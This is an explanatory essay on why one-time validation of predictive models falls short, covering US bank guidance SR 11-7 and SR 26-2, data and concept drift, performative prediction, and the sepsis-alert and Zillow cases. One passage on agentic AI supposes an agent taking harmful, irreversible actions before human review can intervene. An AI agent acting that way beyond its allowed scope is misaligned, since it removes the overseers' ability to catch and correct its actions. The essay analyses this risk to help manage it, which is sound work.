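# Drift, bias and autonomy as risks beyond traditional model validation

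## What model validation checks and what it assumes

Model validation is an independent check that a model performs as expected for a stated use, and it includes a description of the model's limits. The practice developed in banking, where models price securities, estimate losses and help decide who gets a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validation in 2000. In 2011, it issued much more comprehensive guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve. Developers of large AI systems now follow a similar routine, testing a model before release and publishing the results. In both fields the most intensive testing happens before anyone relies on the model, so how useful the results are a year later depends on how much has changed since.

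A hypothetical US bank with $50 billion in assets makes personal loans. Its model takes in an applicant's income, debts, past missed payments and a few dozen other facts, and produces one number, the probability that the applicant will default within 12 months. A loan officer looks at the number and approves or refuses the loan. Real credit models are similar. The European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), a five-year examination of the models that large euro-area banks use to set their capital, found past missed payments among the inputs of over 90% of the default models for households and small firms. Those models also estimate default over one year.

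The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, describes a model as having three components, which take in data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and report those estimates to users. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The lender's model could be wrong, predicting a 2% default rate for applicants who default at a rate of 6%. Even if it were right, it could cause harm if the bank started using it for small-business loans because the software was already available.

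### The three parts of validation

The validator first checks **conceptual soundness**, which means whether the design suits the model's purpose. This includes asking why the inputs and the definition of default were chosen, and whether the loans in the development data resemble the loans the bank is about to make. The last point is hard for the lender to check because it knows the outcomes only of people it approved. The validator also changes the inputs slightly to see how the output responds. If a $50 change in monthly income moves the predicted risk from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable. The 2011 guidance also recommends changing several inputs at once, because problems can arise from their interaction. For complicated models whose theory is hard to examine, the agencies now accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

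**Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For example, if the developers used loans from 2021 to 2023, the validator might compare the model's predictions for 10,000 loans from the first half of 2024 with a full 12 months of payment records for each loan.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
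|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1%) | 5,000 | 50 | 47 |
| Middle (4%) | 3,000 | 120 | 126 |
| High (11.5%) | 2,000 | 230 | 239 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 412 |

If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of n × p × (1 − p) over the three bands, or about 19. If the predictions are right, the total should then fall between roughly 362 and 438 in 95 cases out of 100, and the actual total of 412 is well within that range. In practice, defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers together, so the true range is wider. The model also ranks people well, since the high band defaulted at about thirteen times the rate of the low band. Level and ranking need separate tests, because doubling every prediction would raise expected defaults to 800 without changing the ranking.

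Under the 2011 guidance, good results on a holdout sample (data set aside from the development period) are no substitute for a back-test. The lender could test the model on a random tenth of the loans from 2021 to 2023 to check whether the developers had fitted noise, but that test would not show how the model performs in 2024.

**Ongoing monitoring** repeats such checks after approval. In the 2011 version, this included verifying that data feeds stay accurate and that every code change is approved and recorded, and benchmarking the model against alternatives, such as a credit bureau's score. It also included reviewing overrides, the cases in which loan officers set the model's answer aside. If their overrides consistently improve results, the officers know something that the model leaves out. Because the lender waits a year for each outcome, it also needs what the agencies called early-warning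 metrics, such as the share of new borrowers who miss one of their first two payments.

### Who checks, and how hard

Validation depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and can force a change in it. In 2011 they said this requires the right incentives, competence and influence. At the lender, a validator whose bonus rises with loan volume has the wrong incentives. One who has never worked with credit data lacks competence, and one whose reports go unread by senior managers has no influence, however good the work is.

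A bank also has to know what models it has, so it keeps an inventory that lists each model's purpose, inputs, owner and validation dates. The 2011 guidance suggested recording which models feed into others. It also included "the time frame during which the model is expected to remain valid", which is something like an expiry date for the validation.

Materiality determines how much effort each entry deserves. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, bases it on exposure, meaning how much business depends on the output, and purpose, meaning what the output is for. The guidance considers materiality together with inherent risk, which rises with complexity and the number of assumptions. The lender's default model would rank high on nearly any reading, because it guides decisions across a whole loan portfolio. If a bank judges a model immaterial, the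 agencies expect it to do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and notice when it becomes material.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models that day (*Model Risk Management*, OCC, 2026). The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to cut unnecessary burden and fit supervision to each bank's risks.

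The 2026 text is 12 pages long, down from 21. In 2011 the agencies told banks what they "should" do in almost every paragraph; now they mostly describe what "sound practice" involves. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The threshold had been $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Orrick also lists what the agencies removed, including early-warning metrics, the analysis of overrides and the test that runs an adjusted model beside the original. The agencies kept the three parts of validation and effective challenge, though they now say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigor "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick reads that as a notable retreat from independence. The change looks smaller given that the agencies had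 already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes.

SR 26-2 adds the word "financial" to the definition of model risk. The 2011 guidance defined it as the possibility of "adverse consequences" from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused. SR 26-2 defines it as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Suppose the lender's model overstates the risk of a sound applicant, and the loan officer refuses her. She may lose a car and, as a result, a job, while the bank loses the interest on one loan. Under the 2026 definition, her loss counts only to the extent that it becomes a financial cost to somebody, and the surrounding text is about costs to the bank. The older wording left more room for losses like hers, although its own examples were all harms to the bank: financial loss, poor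 business decisions and reputational damage. The Board had already dropped reputational risk from its examination programs in June 2025, according to a note on the online copy of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7.

The agencies state that failure to comply with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. In another footnote, they exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that choose and carry out actions) from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their general risk management for these tools. The agencies also announced that they would issue a request for information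 "in the near future" on banks' use of AI.

The guidance covers only some of the AI that the lender might use on a single loan application. It covers the default model, even if that is a neural network, because the agencies kept non-generative, non-agentic AI in scope. It excludes a language model that drafts the refusal letter. It also excludes an agent that collects the applicant's bank statements, runs the default model and issues the approval, so the most thoroughly validated component would be part of a system that the guidance does not cover. The exclusion may change less than it appears to, because the 2011 definition covered methods that yield "quantitative estimates", which hardly describes drafting a letter. But the agencies had at least asked for "a rigorous control process" for approaches outside that definition.

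### System cards as a form of validation

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own version of the validation report, called a system card, with a new model. It identifies the model version, describes the safeguards and reports the tests that staff and sometimes outside testers ran before release, such as those for dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse. A system card is similar in form to a bank's validation report, since both cover a particular version, a set of tests, stated limitations and a decision to release.

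She would also notice that the testing of a general-purpose assistant has only a weak counterpart to a bank's outcomes analysis. The lender can count defaults because it learns within a year whether each borrower defaulted, but the assistant has no single outcome like that, so its developer relies on test questions and simulated situations. The assistant's stated use is also far broader than the credit model's. The developer usually writes the card about its own product, so the reader has to judge how independent the testing was. If the lender uses the assistant in its customer chat, the card covers only the configurations the developer tested. Nobody has tested the assistant in combination with the lender's own instructions, customer records and connected tools unless the lender has.

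Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the banker's method to AI agents more literally. They work in the Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. A bank computes the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share lost in a default, times the amount owed. A $10,000 loan with a 4% default risk and a 60% loss has an expected loss of $240. Nagaraj and Lee replace these terms with the probability that an agent takes a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", the extent of what the action can reach. They keep much of the rest of the method, including inventory, effective challenge and monitoring. They argue that capital has no analogue, because the money a bank holds against bad loans cannot undo an irreversible action. Their formal result is that only prevention works against such harm, but it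 assumes that review cannot intercept the action in time. They describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative, so it is best used to see where the analogy is weak.

### Five premises

Suppose the lender's validator did excellent work and approved the model in January 2026. That approval would be enough in 2027 or 2028, with no further checks, if five conditions all held. Neither the bank guidance nor the developers set these conditions out as a list.

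1. **The data and the outcomes keep their relation.** An applicant with a given income and payment record defaults about as often in 2027 as a similar one did in 2024. The mix of applicants also has to stay reasonably close to the mix in the test, because the 412 defaults were an average over that mix.

2. **The model stays as tested.** The lender runs the same formula, fed by the same data sources through the same software. Nobody retrains it, and no vendor changes a component.

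3. **The chosen target and the average error capture what matters.** The lender's target is default within 12 months, so a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as a success. The back-test compares totals, and in a total, predictions that are too high for some people cancel predictions that are too low for others.

4. **The model gives an output on which a person acts.** The loan officer stands between the number and the money. She can notice that an applicant's recorded income has an extra zero, and until she acts nothing has happened that the bank cannot take back.

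5. **The model can be judged alone.** Its errors do not feed into the bank's other models, and they do not coincide with errors at other lenders that buy the same data or the same software.

If f is the model and P is the joint distribution of applicants and outcomes, a back-test estimates the average loss L(f, P) at the time of the test. The lender later cares about the total harm from its lending at some date t. The first premise lets it use the old P in place of the P at date t, and the second lets it do the same with f. The third lets it use L as the measure of the harm that matters. The last two mean it needs to measure nothing else, because harm arises only through the estimate when a person is in charge of the action, and the lender can add up the harms one model at a time when the models don't depend on each other.

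The five premises are jointly sufficient, but none is strictly necessary. When one fails, the old test is no longer adequate evidence, but the model may still be accurate. The economy can shift without affecting the model's accuracy, and a retrained model may be better than its predecessor. The premises also hold only for a time and to a degree. A default model might deserve trust for two years in a quiet economy but for only two weeks in a banking crisis. The expiry date in the 2011 inventory makes sense only if the premises are limited in some such way.

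### Whether validation was ever static

People who work in bank model risk departments will object that validation is not a one-time exercise. The 2011 guidance states that "Validation activities should continue on an ongoing basis after a model goes into use". Both texts include monitoring as one of the three parts of validation and ask banks to assess risk in the aggregate. Their wording compares with the premises as follows.

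| Premise | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The relation holds | Monitor changes in clients, products and markets; review every model at least annually | Monitor the same changes; frequency depends on the model |
| The model stays as tested | Validate material changes before implementation | Let the frequency and scope of changes inform the timing of validation |
| Target and average error suffice | Use a range of tests, since each has weaknesses | Compare outputs with outcomes in light of objectives and business use |
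| A person acts on the output | Track overrides; keep to the intended use | Keep to the intended use; agentic AI out of scope |
| The model can be judged alone | Assess interactions, dependencies and shared data or methods | Assess the same, in nearly the same words |

The objection is largely right about the rule. Supervisors did not assume that the world is stable or that models are unchanging or isolated, and they told banks so at length in 2011. The objection is weaker on the other two premises. Both texts cover whether a model meets its objectives, but neither discusses errors that fall unevenly on groups of people. Both also treat a model as something that produces estimates for people to use in decisions, and their warnings about misuse concern people who apply those estimates wrongly. They hardly mention software that acts on its own before the 2026 footnote, which excludes it.

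How banks validate models in practice is harder to establish, because they do not publish their validation files. The best evidence comes from the euro area, where the ECB's inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. In a separate review of general arrangements for credit models at 55 banks, they raised 45 formal findings, 14 of them on internal validation, more than on any other topic. Banks often lacked some appropriate analyses or adequate numerical thresholds, particularly for back-testing, ranking ability, stability and overrides. Most had no properly formalised process for re-rating customers after a material change to a model, and few had a comprehensive framework for model risk. These gaps are mostly in ongoing validation, where the objection depends on practice being strong.

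Other ECB figures seem worse but are less relevant. Of the investigations into models for households and small firms, 67% produced at least one severe finding on the estimation of default probability. Many of the findings on these models concerned weak ranking or poor calibration, which could have been present from the start. The ECB also concluded that banks could keep using their models, some with restrictions, and attributed part of the findings to unclear rules and differences in how countries interpreted them. All this evidence concerns capital models under European law, so it cannot show how an American lender monitored its consumer loans. However, the inspectors chose the most important credit models, which banks have the most reason to maintain.

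The Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* (August 2013) gives an older and narrower account for the United States. It describes how the largest banks handled the models behind their capital plans, two years after SR 11-7. The weaker banks could not identify all the models they used, had not formally reviewed all of them (including some high-impact stress-testing models), and had no independent staff able to criticise them. A bank without a complete list of its models cannot assess how they depend on one another. The stronger banks kept a current inventory and were open about which models lacked validation. The Federal Reserve gave no counts, so the document shows that some large banks had these failings but not how many.

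More recent complaints run in the opposite direction. Orrick says that SR 11-7 drove heavy spending on documentation and periodic validation, and that industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggested people were applying it more rigidly than the agencies had intended. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model annually. Orrick advises banks, which would like lighter rules, but its description fits the ECB's rather well. A bank can spend a great deal on a thorough check at fixed intervals and have little in place between them. The 2011 text even allowed the annual review to "simply affirm previous validation work".

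Annual reviews can leave the lender unaware of a rise in defaults for many months. At the first review, in January 2027, only loans from the opening days of 2026 have a full 12-month record. If borrowers who took out loans from March 2026 onward began to default more often, complete outcomes would start to show the increase in March 2027, but an annual reviewer who looked only at complete outcomes would not see it until January 2028. Early-warning metrics are meant to shorten that wait, so their removal from the guidance affects its substance as well as its length.

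British supervisors have also found that banks have more work to do on their models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (2026), a letter to bank chief executives, asks firms to prioritise fixing any known shortcomings under its model risk rules, which took effect in May 2024. A few months earlier, the regulator had reviewed auditors' reports on how banks estimate credit losses for their accounts. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) summarises the regulator's finding that the factors now driving credit risk differ from those that existing models were built to capture. The first premise is therefore failing while the models are in use. Neither document gives the number of banks affected or the size of the errors.

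Calling validation "static" therefore misrepresents supervisors' guidance, though it is fairly close to the practice some supervisors found. The US agencies have withdrawn the text that most fully answered this criticism. Since April 2026, a bank that lets its monitoring lapse departs from what the agencies describe as sound practice, but an examiner may object only if the lapse is an unsafe or unsound practice or breaks the law.

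## Drift in the data and in the outcomes being predicted

The first premise behind the lender's January 2026 approval is that P, the joint distribution of applicants and outcomes, stays close to what it was in the back-test. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), P factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

**Data drift** is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the lender starts advertising on a price-comparison website, which brings in younger applicants with short credit histories. If P(Y | X) stays the same, a model that was right about each kind of applicant is still right. The lender's losses may still rise, because it now lends to riskier people. The model's average error may also rise, because the development data contained few applicants like these.

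**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose rents rise faster than wages, and the default rate among applicants who earn $4,000 a month and owe $800 a month in debt payments rises from 4% to 8%. Their applications look the same as before, so the model still predicts 4%.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed. For example, defaults become more common while defaulters' characteristics stay the same. This can happen in medicine when an epidemic multiplies the number of sick people without changing their symptoms. It is less common in lending, but it can happen. Suppose a rival with access to people's bank transactions lures away half of the borrowers who would have repaid, and its choice is unrelated to the inputs in the lender's model. Out of 10,000 borrowers, 400 would have defaulted and 9,600 would have repaid. The lender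 keeps the 400 and 4,800 of the others, so its default rate rises from 4% to 7.7%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default double for every remaining borrower, whatever the inputs. Label shift therefore changes P(Y | X) as well, but adding one constant (here ln 2, about 0.69) to every borrower's log-odds corrects the predictions.

### What the population stability index measures

Banks commonly watch for drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of borrowers in each score band now with the share at validation. With e as the expected share and a as the actual share,

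PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term can be negative. The usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate shift, and anything higher as a large one. The rule ignores sample size, so a small portfolio can cross a threshold by chance.

Suppose the lender sorts the 10,000 loans from its back-test by score into five bands of equal size. The table compares these loans with two hypothetical later batches of 10,000. In the data-drift batch, more borrowers fall in the riskier bands. In the concept-drift batch, each band still holds 20% of the borrowers, but defaults have doubled in every band.

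| Predicted default rate | Share at validation | Share after data drift | PSI term | Defaults predicted at validation | Defaults after data drift | Defaults after concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 10% | 0.069 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| 2.6% | 20% | 20% | 0.000 | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| 4.4% | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 88 | 110 | 176 |
| 11.5% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 230 | 345 | 460 |
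| All | 100% | 100% | 0.135 | 400 | 527 | 800 |

The data-drift batch has a PSI of 0.135, a moderate shift. Defaults rise to 527, but the model predicts 527, so its predictions are still accurate. The concept-drift batch has a PSI of 0, but the model predicts 400 defaults and 800 occur. PSI cannot detect this kind of drift, because its formula does not include the outcome Y.

The index is hardly better at detecting the label shift in the rival-lender example. The default rate nearly doubles, but the riskiest band grows only from 20% to 21.4% of borrowers, and the PSI is about 0.001. The lender would notice losing almost half its borrowers, but PSI doesn't reflect that loss because it uses only the share of borrowers in each band.

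PSI is still worth computing because it needs no outcomes, so it can reveal within a day that a data feed has started recording annual income as monthly income. Banks often compute it for each input as well as for the score, since higher incomes and higher debts can offset each other and leave the scores unchanged. But a low PSI is evidence only about P(X), and a validator who takes it as evidence that the model still works is assuming that P(Y | X) is stable.

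### A year without outcomes

The lender can detect a change in P(Y | X) only from outcomes, and it waits 12 months for each one. Suppose the default rate doubles from the predicted 4% to 8% for loans made from March 2026 onward. The lender makes about 20,000 loans a year, so it will have made about 20,000 at the higher default rate by the time the first of them reaches 12 months. About 1,600 of those loans will default instead of the predicted 800. If each loan is for $10,000 and the lender loses 60% of it in a default, the extra 800 defaults cost $4.8 million.

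The lender has enough loans to detect the change, but it has to wait for them to mature. The model predicts 67 defaults among the roughly 1,670 loans from March 2026 alone. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is about 8, so the 133 that occur would be too many to attribute to chance.

The lender can shorten the wait by comparing loans of the same age. If a quarter of first-year defaults normally occur within six months, the March loans should show about 17 defaults by September 2026. In this example they would show about 33, some four standard deviations too many. This comparison only works if the timing of defaults stays the same. If defaults rise because of layoffs that reach these borrowers in the eighth month of their loans, the six-month figures will look normal. A six-month window measures only early defaults, so the lender has to assume that these rise and fall with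 defaults over the full year.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

In all these examples the drift comes from outside the bank, but the model's own predictions can also cause it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, begin with a lender that gives an applicant a high risk estimate and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. A lender that retrains on its latest data repeatedly solves

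θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss over D(θₜ)

and each new θ then changes the data again.

Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate p for a group of borrowers and sets their interest rate accordingly, and the group then defaults at a rate of 3% + 0.5p. If the lender first predicts 3%, borrowers default at 4.5%. It retrains and predicts 4.5%, and they default at 5.25%. The next two rounds give default rates of 5.6% and 5.8%, and the rate approaches 6%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable, since retraining doesn't change it. If borrowers react more strongly, defaulting at 3% + 1.2p, the default rates are 6.6%, 10.9% and 16.1%, and the gap between prediction and outcome widens with each round.

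Their main theorem gives the general condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which reflects how firmly the data determine the best parameters. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the one-number example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which the reaction of 0.5 meets and the reaction of 1.2 does not.

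Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases showing that the failure of any one of the theorem's assumptions can prevent retraining from ever converging. In one example, the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses a threshold, and the retrained model alternates endlessly between two answers. A lender could face a similar cycle if it gave every high-risk borrower a payment holiday. The holidays prevent defaults, so the retrained model rates these borrowers as safe. The lender then withdraws the holidays, and the defaults return.

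A model that has converged can predict defaults accurately while causing some of them. At the stable point of 6%, a back-test on 10,000 loans would find 600 predicted defaults and 600 actual ones. Yet in this example only 3% of the borrowers would default if the bank added nothing to their interest rate for predicted risk, so the pricing causes half of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest prediction error when the model's own effects on outcomes are included. This result concerns prediction error and does not imply fewer defaults for the borrowers or the bank.

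They simulated a credit scorer using 18,357 real records from a public dataset. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as how much of their credit lines they used, to get a better score, but these changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. The theorem guaranteed convergence for only one of the settings they tried. The simulation assumed how applicants would react, so it cannot show how strongly actual borrowers respond.

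*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) relaxes the condition. It proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems, and this method converged faster in the paper's experiments. For the lender, however, the label delay means each round takes at least a year. With the example's reaction of 0.5, the gap to the stable point halves each round, so getting from 3% to within 0.2 points of 6% takes four rounds, or at least four years. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't account for outside changes such as a recession in year two.

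### How quickly models age

The broadest attempt to measure ageing is by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) to each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs of model and dataset. The datasets covered next-day weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and next-day closing prices of 11 large US stocks. They chose data without abrupt changes and kept to pairs in which the model predicted well at the start.

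Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair of model and dataset. In each simulation they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and compared its squared error some days, months or years later with its error at the time of training. They report that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a year or so and then failed quickly. In some, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, which an average would not show. On one of the weather datasets, the neural network broke down after about a year of good performance, while the linear regression, trained and tested on the same data, remained accurate for several years.

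Vela and colleagues' results support the claim that drift too mild to notice in a chart of the data can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. A validator therefore can't assume that two models that pass the same test on the same day will last equally long. They also conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. That goes a little too far, because an unchanged model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, which is itself drift.

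The 91% figure should not be applied to credit models. The fifteen airports are in one country and share weather and airlines, and the eleven stocks share a market, so the 32 datasets provide far fewer than 32 independent pieces of evidence. The stock prices also trend, and tree-based models cannot predict a value above the highest one in their training data, so they fail when a price rises steadily. Default within 12 months is a yes-or-no outcome with no such built-in trend.

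In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers trained versions of Gemma 3, small language models that Google released in 2025, to find neck fractures in radiology reports. They trained on reports from 2017 and tested on reports from 2018 to 2022, in sliding 90-day windows. Patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, and the reports' vocabulary and length differed between the two periods. With ordinary training, the smallest model had an average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. A larger model averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062. A validator who tested the smallest model in a single quarter could therefore have recorded about 0.7 in a good quarter or 0.5 in a bad one. These figures show fluctuation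 rather than steady decline, but even fluctuation is a problem for a one-time test. An altered training method raised the smallest model's average to 0.750 and reduced the variation, which fits the finding of Vela and colleagues that durability depends on the model as well as the data.

Recent evidence from finance is thinner. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that SR 11-7-style validation assumes stable behaviour between reviews, but they demonstrate their drift monitor on synthetic data. The British regulator's 2025 finding on banks' credit-loss models included no numbers. It is reasonable to believe that credit models drift, but it is much harder to say how fast a typical one drifts.

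### Two models taken out of use

Hospitals learn outcomes sooner than lenders do, and one of the best-known cases of drift comes from the University of Michigan's hospital. It used a model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical records software, to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital's AI committee switched the alerts off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to false alerts caused by the arrival of Covid-19 patients. The pandemic changed who was in the hospital, which is data drift. It also made a feverish patient less likely to have bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter, so the account is first-hand, but it gives no figures.

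In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between the third week before and the third week after each system's first Covid-19 case, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery.

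Part of the rise in the share came from the fall in patient numbers. If the only change had been that patients who would never have triggered an alert stayed away, the 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would already have given 14%. False alarms are only one possible explanation for the other 410 alerts a day. Some of the alerts may have been correct, because Covid-19 patients were often gravely ill, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues showed that the model's output changed drastically within weeks, and their figures confirm the Michigan nurses' reports of more alerts. They did not measure accuracy, so the figures do not show that the model had become worse at detecting sepsis.

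The sepsis model may have performed poorly even before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of nearly 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The scholarly review *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* notes that the model performed substantially worse in an external validation than its developer had claimed. An independent check on local patients would have found that weakness in 2019, so the case partly supports doing more traditional validation. Such a check could not have found the change in 2020, which staff noticed within a month of the first Covid-19 admission because they had to answer the excess alerts. Staff at the lender get no similar warning when a model's predictions become too low.

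The other case involved much more money. Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, and used its pricing models to decide what to offer. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it would buy in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

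Label delay made the situation worse because Zillow learned how wrong an offer had been only when it resold the home. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it bought about three homes for each sale that could help correct the model.

Accounts differ on how far the model was to blame. Fortune (2021) pointed out that when Zillow paused its purchases two weeks before the closure, it cited shortages of workers and builders, and that it cited its forecasts only afterwards. Investors suing the company allege a third cause, a plan called "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024). They say managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow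 also paid contractors less, many of them turned its work down, and unrenovated homes piled up as the market slowed.

If managers had added the full 7% to every offer, that alone could account for most of the $304 million write-down. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. Press reports at the time said Zillow planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and 7% of $400,000 is $28,000. But 7% is the alleged maximum, and the loss can't be divided between the managers and the model without knowing the average. Another allegation in the complaint suggests a larger role for the model. It alleges that from February 2021 Zillow made initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert, which increased its reliance on the algorithms, according to an order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022).

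None of this has been proved, and Law360's case record for *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. Even a verdict may not settle the technical question, because the case is about what Zillow told its investors, and the company has argued on appeal that its pricing struggles were already public, as Bloomberg Law's *Zillow’s Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before Court* reports. Zillow Offers is therefore weak evidence that drift alone can make a business fail, and better supports the conclusion that it is dangerous to combine a forecast several months ahead with a thin margin and rapid growth, whoever set the final price.

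### Whether retesting and recalibration are enough

A bank's model developers could reply that they have dealt with drift for decades. They test a model on a later period than the one they built it on, as the lender did with its 2024 loans, and they regularly recalibrate it by adjusting the level of its predictions to match recent outcomes. If defaults double in every band, the model still ranks borrowers correctly, and recalibration fully corrects its predictions.

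This reply is largely correct for slow drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines an intensive care sepsis model that researchers trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied, without updating it, to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. These errors matter for the patients concerned, but the decline built up over most of a decade, and a hospital that updated its model every year or two would have had many chances to limit it.

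Testing on later loans and recalibrating protect less well against drift that is fast relative to the delay before outcomes are known. A test showing that little changed between 2021–2023 and 2024 is only one observation of year-to-year drift, and it comes from a calm year. Recalibration always uses old outcomes. Suppose outcomes take a year to complete, and defaults double for loans made between March 2026 and February 2027 before returning to normal. The lender's predictions are too low for that whole year. It gets its first complete outcomes in March 2027 and doubles its predictions, just as new borrowers go back to defaulting at the old rate. Its predictions are then twice as high as they should be until complete outcomes correct them in 2028, and the lender would have done better not to recalibrate at all.

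Recalibration can also correct the total while leaving individual predictions wrong. Suppose the default rate rises from 4% to 24% among the tenth of borrowers who live on irregular platform work, and stays at 4% for everyone else. The overall rate becomes 6%. If the model has no input for type of work, recalibration raises everyone's predicted risk by half, and the next back-test matches the overall rate. But the model now overstates the risk for nine borrowers in ten, and predicts only a quarter of the true risk for the rest. Fixing this requires redesigning the model to include type of work.

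The right remedy depends on the kind of drift, so the lender has to diagnose that first. Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining it when a new treatment changes what happens to patients, and sometimes switching it off after an unforeseen event. Vela and colleagues add that retraining needs a reliable trigger, a robust procedure and constant access to recent outcomes. The lender can build the trigger and the procedure, but if its model predicts default within 12 months, it has to wait a year for complete outcomes. It also has to choose how much history to use, since a short window may miss a seasonal pattern and a long one includes data from conditions that no longer hold.

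Scheduled recalibration thus limits how long an error lasts, which for the lender is a little over a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the lender lends in the meantime. Each recalibration also changes the model that the validator approved and can introduce new errors.

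## Changes to the model after it has been validated

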